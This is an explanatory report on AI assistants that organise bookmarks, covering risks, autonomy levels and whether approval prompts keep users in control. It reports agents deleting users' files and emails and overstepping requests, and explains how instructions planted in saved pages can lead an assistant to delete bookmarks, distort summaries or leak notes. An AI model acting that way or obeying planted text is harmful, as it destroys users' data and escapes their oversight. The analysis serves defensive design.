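A bookmark assistant usually has fewer ways to do damage. The five agents that deleted files could run system commands or write their own scripts, whereas an assistant connected only to Raindrop.io can use only the company's fixed set of tools. Bookmarks it deletes go to the Trash first. These protections hold only if the assistant can't access the rest of the computer or delete bookmarks that are already in the Trash.

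### What these cases can't show

Baude's post had over two million views, according to NDTV, and Craig's received more than 1,400 replies in five days. Reports that an assistant renamed files correctly don't get that kind of attention, so newspapers and readers see a selection of the worst outcomes. Journalists are also more likely to pick up a case if the victim is an alignment researcher or the agent apologised in an amusing way.

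The public cases also don't show how often people gave assistants similar tasks. Six serious losses would be alarming in ten thousand clean-ups but remarkably few in a hundred million. The true number of losses is also unknown, since many people who delete their own files through an agent would rather not make it public. The cases therefore can't set an upper or a lower limit on the rate of loss.

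Dataconomy reports that researchers found malicious or policy-violating behaviour in about 18 per cent of 1.5 million OpenClaw agents. That category is much broader than deleting a user's data, so the figure doesn't indicate how risky it is to let an agent tidy an inbox.

These cases are also a poor basis for comparing products. All five file losses involved Claude, but this could be because more people use it for this kind of work, or because its users are more willing to write about their losses. A fair comparison would require the number of tasks and failures for each assistant.

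Repeated reports can also make a case look better confirmed than it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its entry on Yue's case, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), classifies it as an incident that harmed property. AI software wrote the summary and the reasons for this classification, and the page carries a warning not to treat the material as the OECD's official view. The entry and the newspaper reports are all based on Yue's posts and screenshots.

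Even so, one well-described failure can disprove a claim that something is safe. Yue's case shows that an agent that behaves well on a small inbox for weeks may still fail on a large one. Davidov's suggests that a user can't count on finding deleted files in the Trash if the agent uses system commands. Both conclusions depend on the users' accounts being accurate, but not on how often such failures happen.

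There appears to be no published case of a language-model agent ruining someone's bookmark library. The bookmark-sorting extension that angered a reviewer in 2023 ranked pages by how often the user opened them, and Bager's account of Stella includes no mishap. The lack of published cases is mildly reassuring at best, because Stella has existed only since February 2026, fewer people organise bookmarks with an agent than write software with one, and lost links are unlikely to make the news. Owners may also never notice a misfiled page.

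### Who bears the loss?

Users who lose data are unlikely to be compensated. Consumer terms for online software usually provide the service "as is" and limit what the company owes, often to a small sum or roughly what the customer has paid. A limit tied to a subscription fee would be far below the value of 15 years of family photos. National consumer law may override parts of these terms, so the outcome can depend on where the user lives.

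It can also be hard to tell who was at fault. If Claude deletes bookmarks through MCP, Anthropic's model made the request, Raindrop.io's server carried out what looked like a valid instruction from the account's owner, and the user may have clicked to approve it. A log of the request, the approval and the deletion would at least show what each of them did. Baude and Davidov recovered their files with help from Dropbox and Apple, which stored them, so it makes sense to ask the storage service for help before arguing about liability.

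### Instructions inside saved pages

Unlike in the earlier cases, in prompt injection someone deliberately misleads the assistant by planting instructions in material it will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a page in the same input. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to follow the user, but it may still act on an instruction from the page.

Strangers wrote most of the text in a typical bookmark library. Stella reads the stored copies of saved pages as well as their titles, so it could encounter an instruction in an article. The stored copy may still contain the instruction after the site's owner has removed it from the original, so a page saved in 2026 could affect a clean-up in 2028.

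Checking a page before saving it offers only limited protection. Software that extracts the page's text can pick up passages that the reader didn't notice or that the browser didn't show. In a shared collection, another member might have saved the page. A document the user wrote carries less risk, but a note pasted from someone else's message can carry the same risk as a saved page.

Email is more exposed to malicious instructions than bookmarks are, because anyone who knows an address can send a message to it. An attacker who wants to reach a particular person's bookmark assistant first has to get that person to save a page. Someone who puts instructions on an ordinary website would more likely be targeting any assistant that reads it. People who save thousands of links may still collect some of these pages.

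In a closed library, the assistant can read and change bookmarks but cannot contact anyone. A hostile page could still cause it to write a distorted summary, file the page in a prominent collection, or delete other bookmarks. Some website owners might want a more flattering summary, but few people would gain much from rearranging a stranger's bookmarks. The damage would look like an ordinary mistake by the assistant, and the backups and limits on deletion that help with such mistakes would help here too.

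Even an assistant with no email tool can cause information to leave some libraries, through a public collection or an IFTTT rule.

The risk grows when the same assistant can also use email or the web. Tom's Hardware says a malicious message in Yue's inbox could have given an attacker access to every service she had connected to OpenClaw. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) advises users not to let Claude send email without their approval. Requiring approval would also give users a chance to stop a message containing private data, if they recognise what it contains.

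Bager usually has Claude combine the library with the web, which carries this risk even if the bookmark connection is read-only, because Claude could use a private note in a request to an outside website. To prevent that, Bager would have to keep sensitive notes out of the connected library or do the web research in a separate session without access to the library.

Attackers can sometimes reach a user's data without influencing the model. Dataconomy reports that the security company Kaspersky found critical vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's default configuration that could expose private keys and access tokens. Someone with a stolen token could use the connected service directly. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, but giving tokens narrow permissions and short lifetimes would limit the damage.

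### How much protection do the defences give?

Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages and emails, and many add filters that look for suspicious text before the model reads it. They test these defences by planting instructions in realistic tasks and counting how often the model follows them. They often publish the results in a system card, their report on a new model.

A low failure rate in such a test can understate the risk to a large library. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction 1 per cent of the time. If 50 saved pages each contain one and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because those with similar wording tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers can also change their text after a failure, whereas many tests use a fixed set of examples.

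The result also depends on the model and the system around it. A score for Claude doesn't apply to Stella, which uses a different model, and even a score for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wouldn't include the filters and approval steps that Raindrop.io puts around it. A user would want to know how often a planted instruction led to an unwanted change or disclosure in the actual product. Repeating a strange sentence in a summary is a less serious failure than deleting a collection.

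Other defences limit what can happen after the model has been misled. The software can withhold email and web tools while the assistant sorts bookmarks, or require approval before anything leaves the account. These measures work even against new instructions that filters don't recognise, but they make the assistant less convenient. If the tasks are kept apart, a user can't have Claude read their bookmarks, search the web and email a colleague in one go.

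Sorting bookmarks allows a stricter design because the answer can be short. A model with no tools reads a single page and may return only the name of an existing collection. Ordinary software rejects any other answer and proposes moving that one bookmark. A hostile instruction in the page can at worst put the bookmark in the wrong collection, and the software can exclude public collections from the choices. The design is less suited to answering questions about the library, because a summary has to be free text. The page can still influence the summary, and the software has no list of valid answers to check it against.

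## When should the assistant act, ask or leave things alone?

Software that can propose moving a bookmark could just as easily move it without asking. People argued over whether software should act without asking long before language models could sort bookmarks. In 1997, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated the question at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts.

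### Maes and Shneiderman

In 1997, Maes argued that people would have to delegate to software. Twenty years earlier, she said, every file on a computer was where the user had put it. Now the web gave people more material than they could keep track of, and many of them had little training with computers. She wanted software agents that learned a user's interests and worked for them while they did something else. She would want someone else to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it herself, and many people feel the same about sorting 2,000 saved links.

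One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. It would then negotiate within those limits without asking the user to approve each offer.

Shneiderman preferred what he called direct manipulation, in which the user points at visible objects, sees the result at once and can reverse each step. Dragging a bookmark into a folder is an example. He expected agents to be hard to predict and thought handing work to them would weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. He also believed that people want to feel they did the job themselves.

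A mishap at one of the debates helped Shneiderman's case. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent, while a colleague was using it to photograph the event. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the picture, so almost all the photos were focused on a poster in the background and were unusable. Shneiderman thought he was partly to blame for not explaining the camera, and that the colleague and the manufacturer might share the blame.

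Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less by the end of their debate than its title suggests. Maes said that agents complement a well-designed interface, and that users must be able to bypass them and should never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, like a car engine, if the user can still predict what will happen.

They still differed over which problems to work on. Maes had deliberately chosen tasks in which a mistake would do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that always did the right thing. Searching a bookmark library is similarly low-risk, since the user can ignore a bad result. Reorganising one is often riskier, because if the user has carefully sorted their bookmarks into folders, a wrong move means a bookmark is no longer where they put it.

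### Putting a value on each option

Two years later, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed deciding case by case. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had built LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. If the chance was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

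Horvitz gave a value to each possible outcome, such as acting when the user wanted help or acting when they didn't. The program then chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average result if the same situation came up many times. For bookmarks, five quantities are enough:

- *p* is the chance that the user wants the change.
- *B* is the benefit of a change the user wants.
- *C* is the cost of a wrong change.
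- *a* is the cost of reviewing a proposed change.
- *r* is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer catches.

Horvitz's equations have no equivalent of *r*. They assume that once the program asks, the user's answer settles the matter. Approval of a long list doesn't work that well, so the reviewer's mistakes need a term of their own. If leaving the bookmark alone is worth 0, the options are worth:

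```
Act:          pB − (1−p)C
Ask:          pB − (1−r)(1−p)C − a
Leave alone:  0
```

When the assistant acts without asking, the user gets the benefit of every correct change and the full harm of every wrong one. Asking first keeps the same benefit, assuming the user approves every good change, and limits the harm to errors the user misses. However, the user has to review every proposed change.

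Since *pB* appears in both formulas, it cancels when you compare them. Acting loses (1−*p*)*C* to errors, while asking loses (1−*r*)(1−*p*)*C* to errors and *a* to reviewing. The review therefore prevents errors worth *r*(1−*p*)*C*, and acting beats asking when

```
r(1−p)C < a
```

The assistant should skip the question if answering it would be more trouble for the user than the errors it would prevent. Acting also has to be better than doing nothing, which requires *p*, the probability that the change is right, to be above *C*/(*B*+*C*), where *B* is the benefit of a right change and *C* is the harm from a wrong one.

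The figures below are invented and are for the user's time. Suppose a correct change saves 5 seconds of work and reading a proposal takes 4. After a wrong move, the user spends 20 seconds looking in the wrong folder and putting the bookmark back. A wrong permanent deletion takes half an hour to repair, because the user has to find the page again and rewrite their notes. If the bookmark goes to the Trash instead, recovering it takes a minute.

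| Change | *p* | *C* | Act | Ask, reviewer catches all errors | Ask, reviewer catches 20 per cent | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bookmark | 0.90 | 20 | **2.5** | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Delete permanently | 0.99 | 1,800 | −13.05 | **0.95** | −13.45 | **0** |
| Delete to the Trash | 0.99 | 60 | **4.35** | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0 |

The assistant should make the move without asking, even though one move in ten is wrong. Reviewing a move takes the user 4 seconds, and a review that caught every error would save an average of only 2 seconds per move.

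The result is different for permanent deletion, even though the assistant is right 99 times in 100. Asking is worthwhile if the user is a perfect reviewer. If the user catches only a fifth of the errors, asking is slightly worse than deleting without asking, because it takes 4 seconds of the user's time and most of the errors still happen. In that case, the assistant should leave the bookmark alone. Asking is better than leaving it alone only if the user catches at least about 95 per cent of the errors.

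If the assistant moves a bookmark to the Trash instead of deleting it permanently, it can act without asking, because the user can restore the bookmark. This doesn't require a more accurate model or a more careful user. For this kind of task, adding a way to undo the change can help more than having the assistant ask first.

With these figures, asking is also never the best way to handle a single move, whatever the value of *p*. Even with a perfect reviewer, the assistant should move the bookmark when *p* is above 0.8 and leave it alone when *p* is below that. If a review took 2 seconds, asking would be best for every *p* between 0.4 and 0.9. Developers who want users to review changes therefore have a good reason to make each review quick, for example by showing the old and new folders side by side.

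The answers also depend on the library. Suppose someone has kept the same folders for ten years and would lose 100 seconds, rather than 20, to each misplaced bookmark. Acting would then lose 5.5 seconds on average, while asking a reviewer who makes no mistakes would save 0.5, so the assistant should now ask even though its accuracy is unchanged.

Many developers use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person if the estimated chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible or if it would exceed a spending limit. The advantage is that nobody has to guess what a lost bookmark is worth, but the rule doesn't account for the downsides of asking. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the assistant would ask about every move in the example. It would also ask about every permanent deletion, even if the user answers carelessly.

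LookOut let users set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. A bookmark service could offer the same choice as a slider, so that users could choose to be asked more or fewer questions without seeing a formula.

### What the calculation leaves out

Horvitz's LookOut estimated *p*, the probability that the user wanted help at all. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each user did. Someone who has asked Stella to sort their Unsorted inbox clearly wants help, so the uncertainty is about what to do with each bookmark. A language model can give an estimate of its confidence, but that estimate is of little use until someone has compared it with the owner's own decisions.

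Errors in a batch also tend to come together, so a single question can prevent many of them. Say an assistant is 90 per cent sure that 30 restaurant pages belong in Recipes, and it is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Moving them unasked has a 90 per cent chance of saving two and a half minutes and a 10 per cent chance of losing ten, an average saving of 75 seconds. Asking about each page separately saves only 15 seconds on average. Asking once, "Do your restaurant pages belong in Recipes?", takes 4 seconds for the whole batch and saves an average of 131 if the user answers correctly. An assistant that recognises which of its decisions depend on the same guess can ask far fewer questions and get more from each.

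The formula also assumes that every question is a yes-or-no question. If the assistant's best guess at a folder is right 70 per cent of the time, then under the invented figures it is better to leave the bookmark alone than to move it or ask about that one folder. Offering three folders, as MailCat did, can make the question worth asking.

Some harms can't be measured in seconds, such as exposing a private link in a public collection. Setting *C* very high would make the assistant ask or hold back, but the number would be arbitrary. A fixed rule against moving anything into a public collection is simpler.

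The owner may also just want to make the decisions themselves. Shneiderman's point about a sense of accomplishment applies to the person in the Mozilla thread who called their folder structure sacrosanct. They might turn down a perfect reorganisation even if it took none of their time, and a calculation of time saved would not account for that preference. The assistant needs an instruction to leave the folders alone or, better, a lock that prevents it from changing them.

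Horvitz suggested a fourth option for uncertain cases, "doing less". When LookOut couldn't find a definite date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over. Similarly, if an assistant can't determine whether an essay on Japanese joinery belongs in Travel or Woodworking, it could add the tag "Japan", which is almost certainly correct, and leave the essay in its current collection. After a large clean-up, it could also leave the 40 hardest bookmarks in Unsorted, where the user will expect to find unfinished work.

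### Levels of autonomy

Horvitz's method is for deciding on one change at a time. Developers also need to describe how independently a whole product works, and they usually use a scale. Engineers have used such scales for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

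A single scale of automation doesn't show differences between parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

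To remove duplicate bookmarks, software can search the whole library and compare every address on its own, since neither step changes anything. The user should then decide which copy to keep, because that depends on knowing why they saved the page twice. The software can then delete 200 surplus copies faster and more reliably than anyone could by hand. Calling such a product "half automatic" wouldn't show a buyer which of these four steps it automates.

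Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A person who used to file bookmarks now checks the assistant's filing, which may take more patience.

A newer scale describes the user's part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role:

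- As an **operator**, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions.
- As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work, and can edit what the agent does or take over.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives feedback and states preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential.
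- As an **observer**, the user can watch a log and shut the agent down, but cannot otherwise influence it.

In Feng and colleagues' scale, the "consultant" is the user, and the agent does most of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a different scale, in which "consultant" describes an AI system that helps only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the model is. Developers can have a highly capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. When Raindrop.io switched Stella to a more capable model in September 2026, it did not have to make Stella ask fewer questions.

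*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends largely on the tools it has. An agent with only a calculator can do very little even if it runs all day without supervision, while one with many tools can do a lot even if it keeps stopping to ask. The paper adds that whether a change can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a permanent deletion can't be reversed even if the user approved it.

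Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by giving it a set of tasks without help, then repeating them with more and more user involvement until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help an assistant needs to sort a library to, say, 95 per cent accuracy. The paper only outlines the test and reports no results. The test also wouldn't measure how much involvement the owner wants.

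### Where bookmark tools stand

The developers don't say where their tools fall on this scale, so the roles in the table are approximate and based on each tool's documentation.

| Tool | What starts it | What the user decides | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrop.io's suggestions from 2024 | The user saves a bookmark | Whether to pick a suggested collection or tag | Operator |
| Raindrop.io's organisation tips, 2024 to 2026 | The user opens the page | Which prepared changes to edit, skip or apply | Collaborator |
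| BookmarkOps | The user asks an outside agent for a plan | Whether to apply the plan | Consultant |
| BrowserOS bookmark skill | The user asks for a clean-up | Whether to go ahead with the proposed folders | Consultant |
| Stella, if it asks before every change | The user types a request | Which changes to approve | Consultant |
| Stella, if it asks only about big changes | The user types a request | Whether to approve the big changes | Approver |
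| ChatGPT with its default permissions | The user types a request | Whether to allow actions that OpenAI's software doesn't consider low-risk | Approver |
| AI Bookmark Organizer | The user clicks a button | Which folders to include | Observer during each run |
| NeuroMark | The user saves a bookmark | Whether to leave it on | Observer |

Stella appears twice because its help page describes the approval step in two ways. The descriptions differ by a few words, but they would put Stella on different levels.

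According to its Chrome Web Store listing, AI Bookmark Organizer sorts the chosen folders in one run, then reports which bookmarks it categorised, which folders it created or renamed and which items it skipped. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this kind of later review as one of three common ways to involve people, alongside approval beforehand and stopping only when something looks risky. Reviewing changes afterwards suits bookmark moves, which the user can reverse if the report shows each bookmark's original folder, but the listing doesn't include that detail.

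The most automatic tool in the table is NeuroMaster's *NeuroMark*, a Firefox add-on. As soon as the user saves a page, it reads the content, picks a folder such as "Software Development > Python" and files the bookmark there. NeuroMaster calls this "set-and-forget" and says there are no buttons to click. Users can turn the add-on off when they want to file something themselves. If an error occurs, the bookmark goes to a folder named Uncategorized.

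Each mistake here is small, even though this sounds riskier than Stella. A newly saved bookmark has no previous location to be moved from. NeuroMark files bookmarks one at a time rather than in a batch of 3,000, and it can show a notification while the user still remembers the page. *C* is therefore low, and the case for asking is weak. However, the pop-up window lists only the last five bookmarks it filed, so a user who ignores the notifications would have to find older mistakes by browsing. The user also loses any help that filing by hand gives their memory.

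NeuroMark's permissions are much broader than its task. It can read and modify all of the user's bookmarks, and it can access their data on all websites, presumably so that it can read the page being saved. By default it uses the developer's free online service, so users who don't want page content to leave their computer have to set up a local model. These drawbacks are the same whether it files bookmarks well or badly.

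Its listing showed 11 users, no reviews and version 1.0.0 from October 2025, so almost nothing is known about how well it files bookmarks. The tool shows that a developer can build a bookmark tool with no approval step, and that such a tool can have a fairly limited scope.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risk to people grows as they give up more control. Their scale measures how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between fixed paths, picks tools and the values to give them, and decides how long to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own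 code "beyond predefined constraints".

NeuroMark is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of this one. The model picks a folder, and the developer's code does the rest in the same order every time. Stella is higher because the model chooses the operations and their sequence, but it can only use operations that Raindrop.io provides. Claude Code can write and run a new script, so it comes closest to full autonomy even when a person approves each command. A worried user deciding which tool to avoid would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two scales.

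Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research. They grouped these under values such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered what happens to each value as the model gains control. One of their examples of efficiency is organising a user's documents, but they also note that tracing an agent's mistakes through a long chain of steps can be slow and stressful.

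Several of these reasons apply directly to saved data. An early error can spread through later steps. Actions that seem safe one by one can do harm in combination, and developers can't foresee every combination when the model writes the code. Nobody had foreseen what the script that erased 48,218 files would do. People also come to trust a system that is usually right, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

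Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the error. The example supports keeping people in charge of weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about a folder of recipes, where an error does little harm and can often be undone. The paper's examples and published claims support the view that risk rises as agents get more control, but it doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

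Mitchell and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Supporters of full autonomy argue that building complete agents helps researchers understand human intelligence, and that such systems could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most of what people can, to be fully autonomous by nature and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even this kind of AI should remain under some human control, and they found "no clear benefit" in removing that control entirely.

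Feng and colleagues are also wary of full autonomy, but they allow exceptions. One is when the material is too complex for the user to follow, because the user's corrections could make the result worse. They also think careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect anything outside. For instance, an agent could use its own scripts to freely reorganise a copy of a bookmark library, and the owner could then compare the result with the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise recommends limiting what an autonomous agent can reach, for example by restricting its ability to edit a computer's files.

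A practical objection is that people can't supervise everything. The International AI Safety Report says human involvement is important where a wrong decision could do serious harm, but often impractical elsewhere because decisions come too fast or people introduce errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says approving every action becomes impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for each of 3,000 moves, but a much weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues, who accept semi-autonomous systems and object only to those that can escape the limits people set.

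Bookmark users would lose little by accepting the objection to assistants that write and run their own code. An assistant can search, tag, move and merge bookmarks with a fixed set of tools. A custom script does help with some jobs, such as restoring 1,200 bookmarks from a backup file. Even then, the user can have the assistant write the script, try it on a copy and run it once, without giving it general permission to write and run code.

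A more common question is how often an assistant with fixed tools should stop and ask. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that users set limits in advance, have software enforce them and answer questions only about unusual requests. Maes's selling agent worked in much the same way, with a lowest price as the limit. For bookmarks, the limits might be no deletions, no public collections and no changes outside Unsorted.

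The Singapore Consensus would loosen such limits gradually as agents prove reliable. This is sensible where failures are visible, but misfiled bookmarks often go unnoticed, so an assistant could appear to have a perfect record when it doesn't. The user would have to check a random sample of its changes by hand before relaxing the limits.

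## Does asking for approval keep the user in control?

After Stella works out where to put 3,000 bookmarks, the user still has to approve the moves. Reviewing each one for 4 seconds, just long enough to read a title and compare two folder names, would take 200 minutes. Filing the bookmarks by hand at 5 seconds each would take 250 minutes, so a careful review would use up most of the time the assistant had saved.

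Since June 2026, Stella has let users approve all the moves at once instead of clicking to approve each one. But the list to check is just as long, and Stella makes the same changes whether or not they read it.

Some changes may never reach the user for approval, because *Ask Stella* leaves it unclear whether Stella asks about small ones. A reorganisation can consist of 3,000 small moves, and if Stella judges each one separately, none may be big enough to need approval.

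### How often do people say yes?

The largest set of figures on approval comes from Anthropic, which collected them from its own users. They mostly concern Claude Code, which by default asked programmers for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

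People who approve nearly every request may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. But by Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told it to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from users eventually changing a default they never liked. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grew, though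 they watched more closely when a task was risky.

For the same study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software. Claude rated only 0.8 per cent as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in a bookmark clean-up that permanently deletes duplicates.

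Skipping approval prompts sometimes leads to problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

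Security researchers knew about this kind of inattention long before AI agents, for example from Felt and colleagues' 2012 work on Android phones. Later studies of privacy notices found that repeated requests place a considerable burden on users. An agent makes the problem worse because it can produce more requests in an hour than most apps do in a year.

### What do reviewers miss?

Testing whether people read approval prompts requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never actually run.

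Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Someone approving 3,000 moves one by one would reach 50 prompts before finishing 2 per cent of the list.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with automatic review. Even so, 13.6 per cent is below the 20 per cent catch rate that made asking before a permanent deletion worse than not asking in the earlier worked example.

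A misfiled bookmark is harder to spot in an approval prompt than a dangerous command, because the proposed change looks reasonable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes of this kind in programming. Pattie Maes, who argued for delegating to agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman, was a co-author.

Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

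Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had usable results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 on those where they didn't.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its check. When they had completed one correct task since the failure, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, a user who has just caught Stella filing a restaurant under Recipes may check the next few moves and then go back to skimming.

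People who don't write software for a living may review an assistant's actions differently, and their everyday tasks are closer to organising bookmarks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, appointments and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

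In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved the seven unrequested actions 40 per cent of the time, but the rate varied widely by action. Almost nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while about one in five let it announce the trip publicly. Just over a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, even though the prompt described the action in plain language.

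Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a person can decide that a call to the airport is a good idea without having asked for it. The timesheet is a better test, but it was fictional, and participants might have protected their own files more carefully. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision. At that pace, reviewing 3,000 bookmark moves would take over six and a half hours, although a move is usually simpler to judge.

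Yan also tested whether people did better when they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompts appeared. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, including 17 of 29 deletions.

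This group blocked less than the group that decided every action, but some of its members were recruited later, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable. The "never" rules worked as intended, stopping 31 unrequested actions without requiring anyone's attention. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that a bookmark service can't judge its approval step by asking users whether they feel in control.

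### Can software do the reviewing?

In auto mode, Anthropic now has a second model, called a classifier, check any of Claude's actions that could do real damage. The classifier blocks the actions it classes as risky, and Claude then tries another way or asks the user. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

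Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Hartherz warns that "Needs approval" doesn't produce a prompt in this mode, so Claude may then move Raindrop.io bookmarks without asking, even if the user previously chose to be asked.

The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Moving a Kyoto restaurant bookmark to the Recipes folder is none of these, so the classifier would presumably allow it. Automatic review may prevent a disastrous deletion, but it isn't designed to detect misfiled bookmarks.

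The classifier may also have trouble with some deletions. Anthropic lets it see only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes the results of earlier calls because they may contain hostile text. If Claude's apps use the same design, the classifier can't tell whether a call that lists bookmarks only by ID number would delete duplicates or someone's favourite recipes.

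The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode can also misjudge consent. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. The same could happen when a user types "clean up my library", which may or may not cover deletion. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

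However, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Cursor, whose code editor has a similar feature, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats using the feature are interrupted at least once. A user who sees one prompt a day is more likely to read it than one who sees a hundred, but neither company's figures show whether users read the prompts.

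### Approving a plan first

Before moving anything, an assistant can propose the folders it wants to create and the rules for filling them. The user can read this plan in a minute or two. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They evidently think more about plans, although they may reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake.

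Plans can also look better than they are. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. An assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

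Three of the six plans had flaws. Between 3 and 21 per cent of participants who couldn't edit the plans said they didn't trust a flawed one, depending on the task and group. One person wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

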